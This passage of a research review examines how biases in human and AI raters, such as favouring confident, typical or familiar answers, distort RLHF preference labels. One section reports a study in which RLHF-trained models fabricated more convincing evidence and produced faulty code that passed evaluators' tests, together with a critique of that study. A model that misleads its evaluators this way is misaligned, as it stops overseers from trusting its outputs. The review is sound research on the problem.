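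*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from an experiment with 146 second-year medical students. The students learned about hypertension one day and reading electrocardiograms the next. Each student had a lecture on one day and an interactive session on the other, in random order, and both formats used the same slides, cases and questions. In the interactive session, teams of four to six discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after the interactive session, and their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56 standard deviations. They reported that feeling before taking the test, so their test performance could not have influenced it.

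The two results can both be right. The medical students had already worked in teams during their first year, so the format was more familiar to them. They also got an explanation within minutes, while the physics students worried that their errors would go uncorrected. Neither experiment tested whether these differences mattered, but *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports survey data suggesting that they could. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, and the way instructors guided the work helped to explain the lower ratings. These findings are correlational, so the courses may also have differed in other ways.

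A cross-domain answer to the survival question therefore doesn't have to feel worse. Its writer can explain early on why a definition from statistics matters to a patient, and can point out the mistake the reader is about to make. These experiments don't show whether raters would then prefer that answer, because the students never chose between two explanations.

### Judging work that one only partly knows

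The rater in the example could check all of the linear answer but only part of the other. The best experiment on the subject found roughly that raters favor work they cannot check, though it seems natural to expect them to mark it down.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, took over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, and the team recruited 142 evaluators from the school's faculty. About a third of the evaluators had published in that disease area, another third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. This produced 2,130 scores.

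The researchers measured how far an evaluator was from a proposal using the subject keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A professional librarian assigned keywords to each proposal, and the evaluator's publications already had theirs. The less the two sets overlapped, the greater the distance.

The design separates three explanations of how an evaluator's distance from the work might affect scores. If distant evaluators only knew less, their scores would vary more around the same average. If evaluators wanted to promote or protect their own area, close evaluators' scores would shift in line with those interests. The third explanation is that experts notice different things from other people, and that these are not evenly split between strengths and flaws.

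Evaluators gave higher scores to proposals that were further from their own work. After adjusting for each proposal's and each evaluator's average score, the difference between the closest and most distant matches was 0.86 points, about half of the remaining standard deviation. Evaluators were assigned at random, so distance itself caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that experts notice more problems, because most readers can see a proposal's promise but need knowledge to see its flaws. Self-interest fits the data less well, partly because self-interested evaluators would treat familiar topics and conventional ideas alike, and these evaluators did not.

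On this evidence, an oncologist comparing the two survival answers should be harder on the linear one, since it lies wholly within medicine, and more lenient towards the statistical part of the cross-domain answer. Here, that would favour the better answer. But if the statistics were nonsense in technical language, a medical rater might let them pass and prefer the cross-domain answer anyway.

The experiment is less informative about raters without specialist training. Its evaluators had published an average of 101 papers each, and even those furthest from the topic were medical researchers who could follow most of what they read. A lay rater lacks expertise in the subject matter of both survival answers. The evaluators were also judging whether an idea was promising, which leaves room for generosity. Someone deciding whether an answer is correct may be more suspicious of an unfamiliar claim.

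Even a rater who understands each field in a cross-domain answer separately could miss the point, because the point is in how the fields combine. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a proposal plans to integrate its fields. Using one medical reviewer and one statistician would not necessarily solve this if each approved their own part and neither checked the connection.

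### How reviewers treat work that joins fields

The largest study of grant decisions supports the idea of a penalty for interdisciplinary work. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 field codes and give each chosen code a percentage. The researchers arranged the fields in a hierarchy by how closely they are related and gave each proposal an interdisciplinary distance (IDD) between 0 and 1. A proposal in one field scores 0. The score rises when the percentages are more even and when the fields are further apart, so biology with art counts for more than biochemistry with genetics.

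Their fitted line for the chance of funding is

$$P(\text{funded}) = \sigma(-1.355 - 0.403 \times \text{IDD})$$

A proposal with an IDD of 0 has a 20.5% chance of being funded, compared with 14.7% for one with an IDD of 1. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for the year, the main field, the number of codes and the type of institution. Nearly every field had less success with interdisciplinary proposals, including weak fields that should have gained from working with stronger ones, so weak partners dragging down strong fields does not fully explain the pattern. Limited European data are consistent with this finding. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* reports that interdisciplinary applications to the European Research Council had a lower success rate in each of the first four years of its two main grant schemes.

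Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, which comes close to the idea of joining fields. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel on the 10-point scale. The actual relationship was curved. A little novelty raised scores, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop.

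This result is weaker than the one on distance because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. It rests on 689 scores of proposals from the host university, with statistical adjustments for topic, length, number of references and the author's record. The result also applies only partly to the survival question. Epidemiologists already know that screening inflates survival rates, so the cross-domain answer is new to the rater but would hardly count as novel by this measure. In the experiment, unfamiliarity to the evaluator and novelty to the whole literature had opposite effects on scores.

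A much larger study of journals found both a penalty and a reward. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, examined 128,950 manuscripts that authors had submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics, including rejected ones. They measured breadth twice, once from the title and abstract (the topic) and once from the references (the knowledge base). Both measures use the same index:

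$$I = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a paper's material that belongs to field $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two fields, which is 1 when the fields are the same. For a paper that is half medicine and half mathematics, with a similarity of 0.4 between them, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the index is 0.3. If the split were 90 to 10, the index would fall to about 0.11.

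A topic one standard deviation broader was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of acceptance, while references broader by the same amount were associated with a 0.9-point higher chance. Over the full scale from 0 to 1, the penalty for a broad topic would be five to six points. That is about the same as the Australian gap, but these journals accepted a little over half of the manuscripts in the data, so the loss is proportionally much smaller. Xiang and colleagues call the effects surprisingly small, given how widely researchers believe that journals penalise such work.

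Broad references also reduced the penalty for a broad topic. The fitted coefficients imply that this penalty disappears once the references are about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average, a level few manuscripts would reach. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, showed no penalty for either kind of breadth. Xiang and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Seeber and colleagues, which found a smaller penalty for research proposals that were not judged by disciplinary panels. Both findings suggest that the penalty is avoidable, because it depends on who is judging and what they think they are there to judge.

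It isn't obvious which kind of breadth the cross-domain answer has. Its topic is cancer screening throughout, and it uses statistics to settle a medical question, so it resembles the papers with narrow topics and broad references that reviewers favoured. But references are easy to add and easy to ignore, whereas a reader has to understand the statistics to get anything from this answer.

Novelty can also raise ratings. Xiang and colleagues cite a finding by Teplitskiy and others that journal reviewers rated more novel manuscripts more highly. Xiang's group expects reference-based measures of novelty to behave like their own measure of broad references, which may be why this result differs from the one for grant proposals. Journal reviewers also see a paper's results, while a grant panel has to imagine them. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences*, a review that grades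 the quality of its evidence, says only that peer review is "probably anti-innovation". A chatbot's answer is finished, like a manuscript, but the rater often has no results to look at and must judge the reasoning alone.

### Resemblance to answers that raters already accept

Raters may reward familiarity more than breadth. Zhang and colleagues based their model of typicality bias on findings from psychology that people like what they have encountered before, overestimate what comes easily to mind, and examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

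They then looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. From these pairs, they estimated the weight on typicality at about 0.6, and the estimate changed little when they measured typicality with a second language model.

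This study is the closest in this section to RLHF because it uses ratings of chatbot answers. Its weakness is that people also supplied the correctness ratings. If ease makes a false answer seem true, it will raise the answer's ratings for both correctness and helpfulness, and matching on correctness will underestimate the bias. The estimate could also be too high, because the more typical of two correct answers may be better organised or closer to what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the answers by whether they joined several fields, so the result does not show that cross-domain answers get lower ratings.

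### When the time is short

A tight time limit gives raters a reason to favour whichever answer is quicker to judge, but none of the experiments above varied the time people had. Research on expertise gives the idea some indirect support. Boudreau and colleagues describe studies in which experts judged more discerningly than other people in the same time or less, because they recognise whole patterns at once. An epidemiologist might need only seconds to see that a survival rate can't answer the user's question. A time limit would then most impair the judgements of lay raters, who most need to look things up.

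Hurry could also favour the cross-domain answer. A rater with no time to check either answer might judge by appearances, and the cross-domain answer looks expert because it has a definition, an example and a mention of randomised trials. Whether hurry helps or hurts that answer may depend on what the rater expects a good answer to look like.

### When the penalty is deserved

None of the peer review studies had a measure of how good the work really was. A lower score for work that joins fields is a bias only if the work deserved a higher one. The survival example has a known correct answer, but a grant panel never has one, and even the finished research may not show what score the proposal deserved.

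There are good reasons to think that combining fields is risky. Bromham and colleagues point out that collaborators from different fields spend time building relationships and a shared vocabulary, and that combining perspectives can leave a proposal less focused. They accept that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality from narrower ones, and report conflicting evidence on whether breadth increases long-term impact. Boudreau and colleagues cannot rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects on average. They also suggest that experts' rankings are more informative than averages over larger groups of less expert evaluators, particularly for the best proposals. If so, the harsher scores from evaluators whose expertise was close to a proposal's topic were more accurate.

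Xiang and colleagues draw on research showing that audiences tend to give lower ratings to products that fall between categories, such as films that mix genres. Audiences may assume that something with two purposes serves neither well, or be unsure which standards to apply. The products may also be worse because their makers divided their effort too much. Both explanations can be true at once, and the manuscript acceptance figures can't be used to separate them, because the researchers' only proxy for quality was the authors' record of publications and citations.

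The distance between the fields probably matters too. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, discusses three papers suggesting that the most useful new knowledge tends to be distinct from what a person already knows but close to it. Medicine and statistics are close in this sense, and researchers have long combined them. An answer that explained cancer survival by analogy with quantum physics would deserve more suspicion, even if the rater found it exciting.

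Limited knowledge can make the preference reasonable even for a rater with no bias at all. Suppose that linear answers which look right to a layperson are wrong 10% of the time. Cross-domain answers whose familiar part looks right are wrong 25% of the time, because the layperson cannot check the rest. If the errors are independent, pairs of such answers divide as follows:

- In 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of pairs, only the cross-domain answer is wrong.
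- In 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5% of pairs, only the linear answer is wrong.
- In the other 70%, both are right or both are wrong.

A rater who always picks the linear answer will be right in three quarters of the pairs where exactly one answer is wrong, and can't do better without more information.

The same habit causes trouble for the developer because raters who follow it all make mistakes on the same pairs. The reward model then learns to score linear answers higher in every pair, including the quarter in which they are wrong, such as the survival question. A policy trained on such labels could therefore get worse at questions where knowledge from a second field changes the conclusion, even though each rater made a sensible choice.

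The odds change on questions where the obvious explanation is often mistaken. If linear answers that look right were wrong 40% of the time and cross-domain answers 25% of the time, only the linear answer would be wrong in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of pairs, and only the cross-domain answer in 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. Picking the linear answer would then be right in a third of the pairs where exactly one answer is wrong. But a sound linear answer and a misleading one look the same to a layperson, who would need some knowledge of the second field to recognise this kind of question.

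## Experiments that alter the answer or the rating conditions

The studies of fluency and peer review mostly did not use chatbots. Other researchers had people judge AI answers and varied the tone of the answer, the medium, the page where raters explain their ratings, or the training of the model that wrote the answers.

Raters in such experiments can fail by being unreliable or by leaning one way. Unreliability only pulls votes towards 50–50, so only a lean common to many raters becomes the shared bias $b$.

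### Confident wording and missed errors

An early experiment found that raters leaned towards confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions about tone. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to sound cautious and unsure of the topic, a third to use technical language, and a fourth to use short words as if speaking to a child. The models wrote 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid online studies, then marked the errors they found.

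An instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves. With refusals left out, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

| Instruction to the model | According to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
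| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. Unlike an assertive tone, complex language had little effect on how many errors the crowd found.

Because the experimenters set the tone, good writers sounding sure of themselves doesn't fully explain the link between tone and missed errors. But the instruction changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the cautious answers left after excluding refusals may have been to easier prompts. The researchers' check is also small, with about 60 answers per instruction, so the gap between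 12.5% and 24.6% comes to seven or eight answers. A cleaner test would change only the hedges in a finished answer.

Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was above £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

### What an overall score leaves out

Before varying the tone, Hosking and colleagues asked which errors an overall score reflects. One group of workers marked 900 answers for ten types of error, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. They then used a regression to estimate how far each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the prompt) had much smaller weights. Four types had no weight, but they occurred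 in under 1% of answers, too few to show much about their effect on the score.

The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters care less about facts than about getting an answer, or that they don't notice the mistakes. The regression can't separate these explanations, because its record of factual errors came from the same sort of crowd that missed most such errors in the tone experiment.

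The heavy weight on refusals could lower the rating of the cross-domain answer to the survival question. That answer opens with "You cannot tell from that figure", which a hurried rater might mistake for a refusal, while the linear answer opens with "Yes". Nobody has tested this, and the rest of the cross-domain answer is a fairly confident explanation.

Raters' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score also gave scores that matched those errors more closely.

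If raters reward confidence, RLHF should make models more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer evidence for this, which they call preliminary. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68 in their data, but this could be because confidence impresses raters or because good answers sound confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. But the models also differed in developer, size and training data, so a proper test would compare one starting model with and without RLHF.

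Later work supports the psychological half of this argument. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people completed an experiment in which some saw a language model's answers to the questions they were working on. Seeing the answers raised their confidence, especially when the model's stated confidence was included. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a similar problem beyond English. Both papers concern people who rely on a model. A rater chooses between two answers and may never act on either, so the effect on preference labels could be smaller.

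Crowd workers can also miss errors without obviously favoring one kind of answer. *Style Over Substance* (2023) had them judge answers for accuracy and converted their judgments into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Short correct answers scored 963, and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. An eight-point gap means the correct answer should win about 51% of the time. Experts did better but also missed some errors.

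### Raters who explained a choice they had not made

A rater's choice may also be less settled than a label suggests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method psychologists call choice blindness. The experimenter secretly replaces what someone chose with the option they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

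Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why they had selected it. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It didn't show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been A or B.

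Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. The reasons they gave were more varied than that figure suggests:

- In 34.5% of cases, the reason described the answer they had really chosen.
- In 35.5%, it was too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".
- In 21%, it praised something in the swapped answer.
- In the remaining 9%, they pointed out the swap.

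One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The replacement answer said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant called it specific and accurate. Such clear defenses of the replacement were a minority, and more people described their original choice. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap during the task, and nine more described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

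Wu argues that raters form their preferences while answering rather than recalling stable ones. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the 91% figure suggests. The swap came after the choice, whereas ordinary rating software saves the label at the click and nobody replaces it. Someone who can't recall which of two similar answers they picked may still have picked the better one for a good reason. Testing whether the choices themselves are unstable would require showing the same people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

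The result shows that a written reason is poor evidence of why a rater chose an answer, which matters to developers who collect critiques along with labels. It doesn't show that raters favor a particular kind of answer, because Wu did not test whether people accept a swap more readily when the replacement is confident, long or easy to follow. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, which could reflect carelessness, close calls or different tastes.

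### Language models as judges, and labels swapped at random

Developers might replace human raters with language models, so Wu gave fifteen models a similar test. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

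Most of the models could reread what they had just written, which makes the test easier than the human version. When Wu removed the written reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models yielded far more often to open disagreement than to a false claim. When the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Nobody argues with the judge in routine AI feedback, so it is unclear how much this weakness affects preference labels.

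Wu's last experiment measured how bad labels affect a reward model by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. For a small reward model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were swapped. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. The small model's accuracy on new pairs hardly changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

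The Bradley-Terry model predicts most of this, since random errors shrink an answer's lead without reversing it. A smaller lead does little harm on its own, since a developer can lower β to compensate. With half the labels swapped, the votes contain no information. Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection with up to 64 candidate answers, and the model trained with half the labels swapped selected answers no better than random ones. Its scores still kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

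Random label swaps imitate careless raters. In Wu's experiments, errors did more damage on close calls. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small reward model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs. With half the labels swapped, the model's scores still tended to rise with an answer's length (rank correlation 0.39), so a reward model can be biased even when it learns nothing from its labels.

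The experiment can't measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong, and the 91% from the first experiment is not an estimate of that either.

### How many raters a stable score needs

Repeated ratings of the same answers give a more direct measure of reliability. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned 106 Prolific participants in the United States to read chatbot answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. The answers came from 100 conversations in an existing dataset. Participants read or heard the two answers to each prompt one after the other and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each answer had about nine ratings in each medium.

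The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. For a single rater, the ICC was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference small enough to be chance. Averaging over $k$ raters raises reliability according to a standard formula:

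$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

For text, reliability is 0.49 with three raters, 0.56 with four and 0.74 with nine. Statisticians commonly call 0.5 moderate and 0.75 good, so Broukhim and colleagues recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability. About nine were enough for good reliability in audio, but not quite in text. A single rating per answer is well below either level, although a reward model can average out some of the error across many prompts.

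Reliability here means agreement among raters, which a shared bias also raises. Readers in this experiment rated longer answers higher, and so did listeners, to a lesser degree. Any part of that preference that had nothing to do with quality would still have raised the ICC.

Participants also rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or listened. Many raters share this recency effect, but it favors whichever answer comes second, regardless of its kind. If software shuffles the order, the cross-domain answer comes second half the time, and the effect becomes random error. It would bias the reward model only if one kind of answer usually came last, for example because a developer always showed the newer model's answer second. Raters who see both answers side by side, as is common with text, may not show this effect.

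Whether people read or heard the answers changed which one they preferred. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what coin tosses would produce. Agreement was higher where the ratings were further apart, so close calls explain part of the disagreement. The ICC doesn't rule out that explanation, because it also counts differences between prompts, which don't affect which of two answers wins. But a separate statistical test found that the medium shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts, by more than chance would explain. Because the assignment was random, the medium must have caused those shifts, at least for harmless English prompts, American participants and text that models had written for reading.

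### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

A bias that raters share matters most if training teaches a model to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge work that a model produced before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators were 35 people from Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

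The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other, a general one, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed its two easiest tests, which is close to how the evaluators checked programs.

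| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judgements in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to outputs that were no better. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the extra approval. After RLHF, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

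These figures are evidence of systematic bias as well as unreliability. Guessing between two answers is wrong half the time, so random error alone should not push the error rate much above 50%. In the first reading setup, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code for this experiment and found that training had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on whether they sounded right.

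They repeated one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and the fuller passages, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy hardly improved. They did not retrain on the programming task, but noted that the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

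Wen's group replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest labs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the earlier work behind this design had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper doesn't mention cutting the inputs or withholding the passage.

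The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It does less to weaken the finding about people, because evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever had gone wrong in its training. The repaired experiment does not show that the problem disappears, because people did not judge the model's output. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers.

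Both experiments used small models that are now several generations old. Wen and colleagues also gave every evaluator of a task the same time limit, so their results can't show whether more time would have helped. Their passages ran to several thousand words, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

The setup that Chandna's group criticises partly resembles the survival question. A rater who knows no epidemiology, like a reward model that isn't given the passage, can judge only how the argument sounds. The policy's position is different, because a modern language model has probably been trained on a good deal of text about screening and survival rates. It could therefore learn to give the correct answer if enough raters recognised it.

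## Comparisons between groups of raters

The developer's choice of raters partly determines whether enough of them would recognise the right answer. Developers can recruit from the general public, a profession or a particular country, or use a language model as the judge. The clearest way to measure the effect of this choice is to compare different groups' labels for the same answers, but few public datasets allow this.

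### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, although the dataset's creators had assumed that members of the same group would judge alike.

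When two raters disagree, the tie-breaking rule can decide the result. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels (answer A, answer B or a tie) on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge. Over the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

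Some of these reversals would occur even if the groups had identical preferences. Suppose every rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that raters' mistakes are independent. The two raters in a group would then agree on the better answer in 0.8² = 64% of pairs and on the worse one in 0.2² = 4%. When both groups are unanimous, they would pick opposite winners in (2 × 0.64 × 0.04)/0.68², or 11%, of pairs. This is more than the 9.2% Jha found, so that result doesn't establish that experts want something different from crowdworkers. Testing this would require more raters of each kind per pair, to measure how often experts contradict other experts.

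The same doubt applies to Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench. The benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts were both well qualified, but they named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs, almost the same rate as in the first dataset.

### Why a ranking can survive when labels change

Expert and crowdworker labels rank MultiPref's six models in the same order. Switching from expert to crowd labels reverses some individual comparisons, but each model appears in about 3,500 of them, so reversals in its favour largely cancel those against it. The switch changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while the gaps between neighbours in the ranking ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points.

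The ranking was also partly due to luck. Jha calculates that the two closest models had a 38% chance of changing places, and that at least one of the six would move in 28% of resampled datasets. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would move rises to 86%.

A reward model learns which features of a text make raters choose it, and two groups of raters can disagree about those features even when they rank models identically. Suppose each of the six models writes a linear answer half the time, and crowdworkers add 0.7 to the score of any linear answer while experts add nothing. A model gains when only its own answer is linear and loses when only its opponent's is, so the bias gives no model an overall advantage and both groups could produce the same ranking. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would put the linear answer to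 the survival question 0.4 ahead, while one trained on the experts' labels would put it 0.3 behind.

Jha warns that training a reward model is unsafe for this reason, but did not train one and calls the warning a conjecture. It applies if the disagreements follow some feature of the text. If they are random, they should only shrink the gaps between scores, as Wu's random label swaps did. Jha found that the groups disagreed about equally often whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. This weakens the explanation that the groups disagree because the answers are about equally good, although two models of very different quality can write equally good answers to a particular prompt.

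### When experts find an explicit answer obvious

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* comes closer to the cross-domain question because it compares two ways of combining information from 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. In one, a language model followed fixed steps in which it brought out unstated assumptions, looked for what was missing, identified patterns and challenged its own conclusions. In the other, the model responded to a single prompt.

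AI judges from three model families favoured the structured version by 7.6% to 32.0%. When judges from two families chose between the versions without scoring criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2% of the time. Of four experts who compared the versions blind, two preferred the simpler one because it was more concrete and stayed closer to the facts, one preferred the structured one for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

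The experts who preferred the simpler version felt that many of the assumptions in the structured version were obvious to anyone in the field. The paper concludes that AI judges reward an answer for making things explicit, whereas practitioners value information they don't already have. Four people are too few to support a general claim about experts. Even if 60% of all experts preferred the structured version, a random group of four would include at most one who did 18% of the time.

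If the explanation is right, though, it complicates the case for hiring experts. An epidemiologist would reject the linear answer to the survival question because its conclusion is wrong. But if two answers were both correct and only one included the fact that doctors count survival from diagnosis, the epidemiologist might find that detail tedious, even though the user who asked the question needs it. Experts who rate by their own needs could therefore train a model to leave out the step that makes a cross-domain answer understandable.

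Other studies have found large gaps between AI judges and people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), AI judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for human readers. Three of the five judge configurations used the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. *Savaal* (2025), a paper on generating study questions, found that GPT-4o rarely gave questions low ratings and did not match human experts, even after extensive work on its instructions.

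Jha also tested three AI judges on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason, which Jha did not test, is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. If so, replacing crowdworkers with such a judge might preserve some of the crowdworkers' tastes.

### Judging empathy

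Crowdworkers tend to give higher ratings than experts when judging emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rated the helper's replies on 21 measures, and the crowdworkers' average ratings were higher on 18 of them.

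That generosity alone would not distort preference labels, because adding the same amount to every reply's score doesn't change which reply scores higher. But crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts about which replies were good. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts near misses as partial agreement. The median was 0.58 between experts but 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers.

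In one conversation, the helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal difficulty as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's feelings, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive in this part of the data, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. One group of crowdworkers was less reliable than the experts even after an hour of training. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not match the experts' reliability either.

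Ratings from the people who received the support are a reason not to treat the experts as simply correct. In one of the four collections of conversations, recipients had rated how understood, accepted or cared for they felt. Crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than experts did on six of nine measures, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their ratings to be polite, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Still, communication experts are not obviously the best source of labels for how a reply makes someone feel. There is a stronger case for using them to judge whether a reply follows a theory of good support.

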